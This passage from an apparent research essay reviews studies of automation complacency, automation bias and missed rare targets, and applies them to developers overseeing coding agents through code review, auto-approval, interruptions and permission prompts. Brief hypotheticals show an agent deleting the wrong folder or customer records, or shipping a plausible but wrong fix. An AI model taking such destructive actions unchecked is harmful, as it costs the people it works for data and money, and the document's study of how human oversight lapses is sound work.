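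Simple learning may be enough to produce much of this behaviour. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) simulated an operator with a network of connected units that learns from experience. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the difference between constant and varying reliability, the effect of task complexity, and the effect of returning control to the operator from time to time. This suggests that people could stop monitoring a machine without ever deciding that it is trustworthy, although other models might fit the findings equally well.

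### Where people looked

In the 1993 study, Parasuraman and colleagues observed where participants looked only informally, on video, and saw no systematic difference between the groups. Bagheri and Jamieson used an eye tracker that recorded gaze direction 30 times a second, and asked participants after each session how much they trusted the automation. They divided 24 people into four groups of six. One group used automation with constant high reliability, one used automation with constant low reliability, and two used automation that alternated between high and low, with one group starting high and the other low.

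The group with constant, highly reliable automation detected fewer failures than any other group and waited longer between looks at the gauges. Unlike in 1993, the group with constant, low reliability did about as well as the groups with alternating reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original, since they could not obtain every detail of it. Their result, if correct, supports a link between success and weaker monitoring, while the 1993 result would mean that constancy matters more. The replication had only six people per group, too few to settle which result is right.

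A low failure rate could by itself explain poor detection, because people are less likely to notice rare events. Bagheri and Jamieson tested this by comparing only the periods when the automation was highly reliable and every participant faced two failures per ten minutes. Participants in the alternating groups still detected more of the failures. But they had also seen the automation get much worse and had good reason to expect it to do so again, so their closer monitoring could have been sensible. The comparison shows that a machine's history affects how people monitor it, but not whether the participants whose automation stayed reliable were being unreasonable.

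If a growing clean record makes people complacent, the intervals between their looks should keep getting longer. In the constant high group, the intervals lengthened for the first half hour, but then shortened and moved toward those of the other groups. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups or change over the sessions. The constant high group was also the least confident in its ability to monitor the gauges, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that these people knew the automation was imperfect and suspected they were missing failures, which may have led them to look more often. For these reasons, they doubted that complacency explained the group's poor detection.

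Their evidence against it is weaker for trust than for attention. They estimated that their test had only a 30% chance of detecting a difference in trust between the groups. Across all participants, those who trusted the automation more looked at the gauges less often (a correlation of 0.34) and detected fewer failures (−0.39). Those who went longer between looks also detected fewer failures (−0.57). Many of these measurements come from the same 24 people, so the correlations are less certain than they seem. The correlations also don't establish whether trust led people to look away or whether people who looked away saw fewer failures and therefore trusted the automation more.

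*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), a larger and more recent experiment, found little effect of reliability. In it, 96 people watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They detected failures about equally well at all three levels and looked at each display for roughly the same time. Heavier workload made detection worse. People also failed to notice the automation's misses (real problems it didn't flag) about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

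This is evidence against the idea that people always neglect the most reliable machine, but it doesn't show that participants monitored well. A display that is wrong 30% of the time generally deserves more attention than one that is wrong 5% of the time, and participants did not give it much more. A reviewer handling pull requests from several agents would make the equivalent mistake by reading them all with the same moderate care, which is too little for the worst agent and too much for the best.

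### When the machine gives wrong advice

In the gauge experiments, the machine failed to act. Coding agents more often fail by doing something wrong, and people respond differently to that. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of failure directly. Participants ran a simulated environmental control process and diagnosed its faults. Some had an automated aid that gave correct diagnoses for several trials, then without warning either disappeared or gave a wrong one. A control group never had an aid.

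While the aid was correct, people were faster and more accurate and had a lower workload. Speed, accuracy and workload all got worse when the aid gave wrong advice or none, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who lost the aid took longer to reach a diagnosis and were somewhat less accurate. Those who were given a wrong diagnosis often accepted it. Wickens and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice in place of one's own judgment. They use "complacency" for the smaller effect of being unprepared when the aid gives no advice.

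An agent's pull request resembles wrong advice more than missing advice. People who get no advice at least know they have work to do. But if a shop's coding agent wrongly says that a discount is applied twice because of a rounding error, and proposes a fix for the rounding, a reviewer who accepts the explanation may never look for the real cause.

In the study by Wickens and colleagues, everyone with an aid saw it make no errors before it failed. The study could therefore measure the harm from a first failure, but not whether people would have been more gullible after fifty correct diagnoses than after five. It also didn't measure the aid's long-run benefits. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes the trade-off with the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Automation helps while it is correct and hurts when it fails. Someone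 who follows an aid that is right 999 times in 1,000 may do better overall than someone who works alone, even if they would nearly always miss the one wrong answer, provided that it doesn't do too much harm.

### Attention and trust

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem the machine didn't report or to follow wrong advice. People who follow wrong advice may look at information that contradicts it without properly taking it in, so making them look doesn't always prevent the error.

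Parasuraman and Manzey's model includes a feedback loop. When someone busy with other tasks checks an automated display a little less often, usually nothing bad happens, because the machine is reliable, and the person's other work goes better. This encourages the person to check even less. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, but a reliable machine rarely fails, and a person who checks less is less likely to notice when it does. The loop resembles the one in which a reviewer counts unread approvals as successes, but that reviewer is miscounting, whereas people in this model can come to check less without estimating anything.

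Experience offers little protection against complacency, which fits the loop. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They found that automation bias also affected both groups, occurred in teams as well as individuals, and wasn't prevented by training or instructions. Practice with a reliable machine mostly consists of watching it succeed, which may explain why more practice doesn't help. A senior developer may know much better than a junior one what a payment bug looks like, but can only use that knowledge when looking for one. The finding doesn't mean that experts and novices miss the same number of faults.

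*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust. It treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload and people's confidence in their own abilities also matter. Too much trust leads to what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse, and too little leads to disuse. The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do, so people may need to trust a good machine more than they do now.

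Lee and See add that trust can be right on average and still be of little use. It also needs resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a 70% machine and a 95% machine almost equally has poor resolution. Another quality they describe is specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and keeps up with changes over time. A reviewer at the shop might trust the agent correctly on average but too much on payments and too little on help pages. That reviewer would spend the right total time on reviews, but much of it in the wrong places.

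In this account, people can base trust on how the automation works and what its designers built it to do, as well as on its past performance. A clean record is evidence only of performance. A reviewer who learns that the agent can't run the payment tests has a reason to trust its payment changes less, even if none of them has failed so far.

### Whether complacency is a useful concept

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove anyone was complacent. A person with several tasks can't watch one display all the time, so even someone who divides attention as well as possible will miss some failures. To call people complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have looked and show that they looked less often.

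Each failure in the gauge task stays on the screen for ten seconds, so a person who looks once every 30 seconds will see about a third of the failures, however careful each look is. With two failures every ten minutes, a failure is visible for 20 seconds out of 600, and a look at a random moment has a one in 30 chance of finding it. Looking is then worthwhile only if catching a failure is worth more than what 30 looks take away from steering and fuel management. With seven failures every ten minutes, that threshold drops to about nine looks. The replication counted the three tasks as equally important, but that doesn't establish how much one missed failure matters, so detecting a third of the failures could be either far too little or more than the task was worth.

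Parasuraman and Manzey replied with a definition under which a person is complacent only if they monitor an automated system less often than some standard or optimum, and this has an observable effect on performance. The standard might be a calculated optimum, or how well people do with a different kind of automation. This answers the objection in principle, but choosing a suitable standard is difficult. For example, the groups whose automation varied in reliability are a convenient comparison, but they had better reason to be watchful. Bagheri and Jamieson agreed with Moray that firmer conclusions would require calculating an optimal rate of looking, which their own study did not do.

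With such a standard, researchers can also tell when someone checks too much. In later work, Moray paired complacency with scepticism, which means monitoring more often than is optimal. In code review, a sceptic in this sense would still spend half an hour on every spelling fix after a thousand correct ones.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued more broadly that complacency is a folk model, an everyday idea presented as a scientific explanation. Saying that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency replaces one label with another without identifying a measurable process. The idea is also hard to disprove, since any missed signal can count as evidence for it, and people easily extend it to situations that the original research didn't cover. They recommended that researchers study what people do and speculate less about their states of mind.

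Accident investigations provide some support for this. According to *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and near misses involving track workers back to 2005 and classified "complacency and over familiarity" as the most common factor, at 75% of cases. Aerossurance warns that investigators may have used the word as a convenient label. In one near miss, at Bessacarr near Doncaster in 2015, a team walked along a line that was still open to trains, because they had done so safely before lunch. Past success seems to have influenced them, but they had no automation to monitor, and the experiments with gauges do little to explain why they misjudged the danger.

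In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered the charge that concepts such as trust in automation are folk models. They argued that many experiments support these concepts, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. Because these measures are separate from performance, researchers don't have to infer low trust or poor attention from a missed signal alone.

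The reply works well for the laboratory research. Bagheri and Jamieson tested the prediction that people look less and less as the clean record grows, and their data contradicted it after the first half hour, so the idea can be disproved. The criticism still applies to anyone who sees a missed bug and concludes that the reviewer was complacent. It would help more to know how long the reviewer spent on the change, which files they opened, and how much checking the risk called for, but a team can't learn this from the bug and the approval alone.

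Calling behaviour complacent can also lead to the wrong remedy. Moray and Inagaki complained that the label serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when a badly designed system may be at fault. Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors specialist whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance discusses, suggested asking instead whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. A reviewer who doesn't know that the discount code affects refunds needs better information, while one who knows but approves the change because thirty more are waiting needs fewer changes to review or permission to take longer.

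### From gauges to code

Code review differs from these experiments most obviously in how long people have to catch a fault. A failed gauge reset itself after ten seconds, so anyone who didn't look in that time missed the failure. A pull request stays open until someone acts on it, and the reviewer can read it twice, run the code or come back the next day. The share of gauge failures that people missed therefore can't predict the share of faults that reviewers miss. How often people looked at the gauges, which Bagheri and Jamieson measured precisely, has no exact counterpart in review either, because a reviewer who opens a file may spend ten minutes on it or just scroll to the end.

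Developers who watch an agent while it works are more like the study participants who monitored gauges. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent carries on unless someone interrupts it, and the developer often has other work to do. The agent can delete the wrong folder in a moment, so the developer has little time to notice and stop it. When the agent asks for permission instead, it waits for an answer, so the developer can't miss the prompt by looking away but can still approve it without thinking.

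Other tasks compete for attention in code review, as they did in the laboratory. The detection problems in 1993 disappeared when people had only one task, and higher workload made detection worse in the 2019 experiment. Reviewers usually have their own code to write, and at the company that He and colleagues followed, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Protected time for reviewing should therefore help, but it may help less than having a single task did in the laboratory. Anyone who looks at an abnormal gauge can see the problem, while a reviewer can study a faulty line of code closely and still believe it is correct. Researchers can plant faults in agent-written code to test how often reviewers miss them even when paying attention.

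The absence of feedback also applies to code review, where a fault can stay hidden for months. The period of uneventful reliance in Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop can therefore last much longer than a laboratory session.

None of these experiments can show what happens over months. The 1993 study and its replication lasted two hours per person, most of the participants' experience with the machine came from those two hours, and the clearest change in where people looked happened within 30 minutes. A developer who relaxes over six months could be going through the same process slowly, or a different one, such as learning which kinds of change the agent handles well. Laboratory participants had little chance to learn such patterns because the failures occurred at random.

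The advantage of varying reliability may not carry over to code review at all. In the 1993 experiment, people stayed alert when the automation alternated between good and bad every ten minutes. When it got worse, they could see seven failures in ten minutes instead of two. A coding agent's reliability also varies, as developers replace the underlying model or give the agent unfamiliar work. But when an agent gets worse at something the tests don't cover, its pull requests can look as tidy as before, and the reviewer sees the same kind of unchanging record that made people at the gauges less watchful.

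## Experiments on judging and spotting rare events

A reviewer who has seen no faults for months may underestimate how likely the next one is. Even a reviewer who judges the risk correctly may miss the fault when it appears. Psychologists have mainly used gambles to study how people misjudge rare events, and pictures to study how people miss them. Most of these experiments involve no machine that people could come to trust, so they show the effect of rarity alone.

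### Choosing from experience

In many experiments on risk, people read the odds of a gamble before they choose. A reviewer has no such description of a coding agent and must judge it by its past changes. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared choices based on descriptions with choices based on experience, using 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, then chose one button for a draw that paid real money.

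In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled the outcomes. A reviewer faces a similar choice between certainly losing a little time to an inspection and running a small risk of a large loss. Sampling made students more likely to choose the gamble, which corresponds to skipping the inspection.

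Across six problems, the share of students who chose the better option differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were in the direction expected if people who learn from experience act as if rare events were less likely than they are.

The students who sampled drew a median of only 15 times per problem, split about equally between the buttons. Samples this small more often contain too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, they will see that outcome twice on average, but about 392 will see it once or never and only about 323 will see it three times or more. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%. This further reduces the influence of a rare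 event, which is unlikely to be among the latest few draws.

### A flaw in the sample or in the mind

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, used the original data to argue that the students had weighed the evidence normally. Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, holds that people overweight small probabilities. With the true probabilities, the theory predicted only 27% of the choices that followed sampling. With the proportions each student had seen, it predicted 69%, slightly more than the 63% it predicted for students who read the odds.

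In the loss problem, students' choices depended a lot on which outcomes they happened to see. All twelve students who saw the 32-point loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as expected.

Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The median correlation between the students' estimates and what they had seen was 0.97, so they had accurately remembered samples that were misleading.

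Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even beyond what sampling error explains. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, found the gap between the two kinds of decision less robust than researchers had assumed. They attribute it largely to differences in what people know about the possible outcomes. Someone who presses a button seven times may never learn that a loss of 32 can happen, which anyone who reads the odds already knows. Sampling error seems to account for most of the original gap, and researchers dispute how much remains.

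Reviewers are better placed than a student with an unlabelled button because they know that coding agents make mistakes, but they may not know every kind of mistake. If the shop's agent has never deleted customer records while tidying a database, the colleague may not have considered that it could. On Hadar and Fox's account, a clean record should mislead people most about faults they haven't imagined.

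### What fifty clean changes suggest

Suppose each of an agent's changes has a 2% chance of containing a fault, and 100 reviewers each fully check fifty changes. About 36 of them will see no fault, 37 will see one and 26 will see two or more. The 36 who see none have made no mistake, but their experience makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

A reviewer who starts from the Beta(1, 9) prior used earlier will estimate the fault rate at 1 in 60, or 1.7%, which is close to the truth, while one who goes only by what they have seen will estimate it at zero. When a fault costs $2,000, both estimates lead the reviewer to skip a $50 inspection, which is the right choice because inspecting would prevent only $20 in losses on average. When a fault costs $10,000, inspecting would prevent $100 on average, so a reviewer who estimates zero is wrong to stop inspecting. The evidence justifies lowering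 the estimate from 10% to 1.7%, but not to zero.

Giving more weight to the agent's recent changes can also be reasonable, for instance after the developer has replaced the model behind it. But if the fault rate is stable, a failure on the third change is as informative as one on the fiftieth.

Hertwig and colleagues' students also saw the true outcome of every draw, whereas a reviewer may count a faulty change as a good one.

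### Searching for rare targets

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the person examining it moves on. The gauge readings in the monitoring experiments did not, so searching a still picture is closer to code review in that respect.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

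People missed fewer targets in total when targets were rare. At these rates, they would miss 35 of the 500 targets in 1,000 pictures when targets were common, and 3 of 10 when they were rare. So as a team's agent improves, its reviewers could catch a smaller share of the faults even while fewer faults reach the main code.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A fault rate of 1 in 60 covers many kinds of fault, so a reviewer might meet one particular kind, such as a time-zone error that appears only when the clocks change, once in several thousand code changes.

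### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets were rarer, people gave up sooner on pictures that contained none and wanted more evidence before calling a doubtful item a target. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change. Wolfe and Van Wert therefore proposed a quitting threshold, which governs how long someone searches before answering "no", and a separate decision criterion applied to each item the person looks at.

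In code review, a reviewer who quits early might approve after opening three of eight changed files. A reviewer with a stricter criterion for flagging problems might open all eight, notice an odd line in the refund code, and decide it's probably fine. More time would help the first reviewer but might do little for the second.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's decision criterion moved toward "no target" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

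The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after each picture whether they had been right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through. People then called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue if they got feedback, and more of them blue if they didn't. Reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was correct, so laboratory results may overstate how much they raise their standard of evidence for reporting a fault. Some might even start objecting to trivial problems as real faults become rare.

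Psychologists still disagree about the quitting threshold. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* supports it with evidence that people often miss rare targets because they never looked at them. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it for moving displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of displays and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, much of the effect is a lapse of attention, which is harder to defend than a decision to stop early because a target is unlikely.

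### Answers given too quickly

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people had noticed many of the targets they failed to report. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among up to 18 objects, such as toys, birds and clothes. Half could press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction allowed | Tools missed, correction allowed |
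|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as the first group. Nobody told participants when they were wrong, so those who corrected themselves had noticed their mistakes on their own. After hundreds of pictures without a tool, they had apparently answered "no tool" before they could stop themselves.

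The participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, and the finding may apply mainly to fast, easy searches. According to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, later studies found that letting people correct their answers made only a marginal difference in difficult searches. This makes sense if people often never look at the target, because they would not know they had made an error.

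Permission prompts resemble Fleck and Mitroff's task more than pull requests do. A developer who has allowed fifty harmless commands may press the key to allow the next one and realise a second later that it deletes the wrong folder, when the agent may already have run it. A team could require a short wait between approving a pull request and merging it, but this would help only with faults the reviewer had half noticed.

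Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty responses explain radiologists' errors, since radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, nevertheless found that radiologists missed many more cancers when cancer was rare. They added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in one session. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of them in the later session. The consequences of a mistake also differed, since a false alarm in the clinic means calling a patient back for more tests.

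Other medical studies found no such effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study in which rarity did not significantly affect accuracy, and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. The evidence is therefore mixed for slow, expert searches, which are the most like a careful code review.

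### How much of the effect is reasonable

A sensible reviewer will also miss a larger share of faults as they become rarer. In the earlier example, thirty minutes of reading costs $50 and finds 60% of faults. If a missed fault costs $5,000, the best reading time falls from about 73 minutes for an untried agent to 14 minutes after fifty clean changes, and the share of faults missed rises from 11% to 65%. But if the estimated fault rates are right, about eleven faults per 1,000 changes get through in both cases, because the later changes contain far fewer faults.

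Demanding more evidence can be reasonable too. Suppose the odd line in the refund code is a pattern twenty times as common in faulty changes as in sound ones. It raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 69% if the agent is untried, but only from 1.7% to 25% if the agent has made fifty clean changes, so the reviewer is right to be less alarmed in the second case. But a 25% chance of losing $2,000 still justifies a $50 investigation. A reviewer who sees the line and approves it because the agent is usually right gives the clean record too much weight.

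The misses that Fleck and Mitroff's participants corrected have no such justification, since participants reversed those answers as soon as they could. A reviewer would also be wrong to skim a change to the payment system as fast as a change to a help page, but intending to be more careful may not be enough. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed tools even after being warned that tools would be rare and told to resist answering "no" automatically. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* concludes that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the effect, even when they know that the rare target is important.

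Practice with known targets seems to work better than warnings. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people missed fewer rare targets when the experimenters mixed in pictures with known targets and gave feedback on them. The benefit depended on how often the same target appeared in those extra pictures. Practice on payment bugs might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a security hole.

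## Acceptance and auto-approval in tool usage data

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours, while many developers use the same coding tool for months. The companies that make these tools log what users accept, approve and interrupt, and some have published how these numbers change as users gain experience. The logs cover far more people than any experiment, and those people are doing their own work. But, like review records, the logs can't show whether a developer read the code.

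### Accepting suggested code

The oldest figures come from code completion, which Copilot offered before it became an agent, suggesting the next lines as a developer typed. In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) analysed 934,533 Copilot users and found that people accepted a larger share of suggestions the longer they used the tool. According to ITPro's *GitHub*, a news report on the research, users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months, 32.1% in the next three, and close to 34% in the sixth month.

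Dohmke, then at GitHub, and his co-authors wrote that developers using Copilot "continue to trust it more with increased usage". They also credited product improvements and users' growing skill with the tool, either of which could raise acceptance without a change in trust. ITPro gives an acceptance rate of 26% at Copilot's launch, after a year-long technical preview. Later users accepted more than that even in their first three months, so experience probably doesn't explain the whole increase, although the two figures may cover different kinds of user.

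The average could also rise because people who disliked the suggestions stopped using Copilot. Dohmke and colleagues partly dealt with this in a regression on the number of suggestions accepted. For the same number of suggestions shown, they found about 0.05 more acceptances for each day since the developer had started. The result held when they added individual fixed effects, which compare each developer only with their own behaviour at other times, so departures alone can't explain it. But Copilot was also improving as each developer gained experience, and this comparison can't separate the effects of experience from those of the improvements.

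People may also accept more because they are less able to judge the code. The fifth of developers who had been least active on GitHub before using Copilot accepted 31.9% of suggestions, compared with 26.2% for the most active fifth. That gap is slightly larger than the total rise over six months. Dohmke and colleagues take it to mean that less experienced developers benefit more, but those developers may also notice fewer faults. Designers using coding agents accepted generated code 14% more often than engineers did, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* The designers may have asked for simpler things or noticed fewer problems.

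*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports a much steeper rise at one company, from 4.7% to 38.0% over six months. The rate then held at 35–38% while the volume of generated code grew enormously, which the paper presents as a sign of sustained quality. Only about 4% of the company's engineers used the tool in its first month, so the later rate comes from a largely different group of people. Users also copied less code from the tool's chat as they moved to a mode where it acted directly. Some of the rise may therefore come from people accepting code that they would previously have copied.

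In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared individual decisions in logs of about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. Before accepting a suggestion, developers had typically accepted a larger share of the previous week's suggestions than before rejecting one, and the difference was statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues think this points to a feedback loop in which satisfaction with the tool leads to further use and trust.

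The same pattern would appear even if nobody's trust ever changed. Suppose one developer always accepts 40% of suggestions, another always accepts 10%, and each sees 100. Forty of the fifty accepted suggestions come from the more accepting developer, so the average past acceptance ratio is 34% for accepted suggestions and 22% for rejected ones.

The number of suggestions a developer had recently seen, a better measure of exposure to the tool, did not differ significantly between accepted and rejected suggestions. Jiang and colleagues found the same significant features whether they looked back 7, 30 or 60 days. This is evidence against the idea that developers accept more suggestions just because they have seen more, at least over two months.

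Developers at the company also accepted more suggestions in older versions of their editing program. The company attributes this to its AI model having learned from older code and suiting the newer versions less well. If so, developers accepted fewer suggestions when the suggestions were worse, as we would expect if they were reading them.

### Auto-approval and interruptions in Claude Code

Accepting a few lines of code risks little because the developer can still change or delete them, but an agent that runs commands without approval can do damage before anyone sees the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how often Claude Code users allow this. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which requires no manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

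Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. On this view, the extra interruptions are a sign of active monitoring, and people can oversee an agent well without approving everything it does.

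The change could be a sensible response to the evidence. By the rule of three, 50 sessions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% per session, and 750 with a rate of up to about 0.4%. A user with 750 such sessions has good reason to stop manually approving every command, provided they would have noticed any failures. Even at 750 sessions, users did not fully auto-approve most of their sessions. The average doesn't show whether most users auto-approve some tasks or some users auto-approve everything. Only the first pattern would suggest that users are judging the risk of each task.

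On Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies build on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks go wrong more often or do more harm, a reviewer following the inspection rule would usually be more involved in them. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. Neither explanation means that the complex work is safer, though people may still check it when it is finished.

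The news site The Decoder interpreted the Claude Code results less favourably, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom "but don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles, but experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The log can't show whether anyone was watching those turns.

### Why users interrupt

If interruptions were replacing the search for faults, people should often interrupt because they have found one. Anthropic had its Claude model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

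| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Corrections are the most likely of these to involve faults, but the category covers very different events. A developer at the shop might tell the agent that discount codes are stored in another file, or notice that it is about to delete old orders. Both would count as context or corrections, but only the second requires the developer to look for danger.

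If users interrupt for the same mix of reasons at every level of experience, interruptions to provide context or corrections rise from 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced ones. Even if all of these interruptions concerned faults, experienced users would catch faults in only about one more turn per hundred. But Anthropic pooled the reasons across all users, and the categories it listed cover only 68% of interruptions, so experienced users may catch more faults than this estimate suggests.

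*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Respondents described intervening when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. A user can often notice these problems from the agent's progress messages, without reading the code closely. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

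Heavy users may also find it harder to monitor an agent continuously. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile of engagement. If Claude Code's heaviest users work the same way, they divide their attention as the participants in the 1993 gauge experiment did, and may interrupt only when they return to a session and find it going in the wrong direction.

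Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyzed Claude Code use at companies that buy Jellyfish's software. It found low human involvement, meaning the user was active for no more than 30% of the time, in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Part of this difference comes from the definition of a turn. Jellyfish ends a turn when the user steps in, so a turn can only run long if the user leaves it alone. Jellyfish also can't distinguish interruptions from messages that add context in its data.

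The interruption data therefore support Anthropic's claim that experienced users stay involved, but mostly in steering the work. They are weak evidence that those users look for faults, because users have no reason to interrupt over a silent defect when the agent appears to be making normal progress and the tests pass. The same users may read the finished code carefully, but the February study did not measure that.

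### Permission prompts, plans and standing rules

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts comes from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3%, but they may come from different users and kinds of prompt.

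If only one command in a hundred should be refused, a careful user will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve without reading. Anthropic tested whether they do more directly by planting a dangerous command among the prompts, and published the experiment with the August figures.

People reject 39% of plans, thirteen times the rate for prompts, which fits how they divide the work with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Plan rejections, like many interruptions, are often about the direction of the work. A developer can insist on the right plan for the discount fix and still miss a mistake in the code that carries it out.

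Users can also avoid prompts by creating allow-rules, which permit a whole category of commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command run through an interpreter such as Python. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes for it, including one that deletes files, so Anthropic considers such rules almost equivalent to allowing everything.

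According to the same announcement, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Commands covered by these choices don't produce prompts, so the 97% figure includes only actions users still had to approve. Users who kept the prompts were probably more cautious than average, so the figure may understate how readily users as a whole let the agent act.

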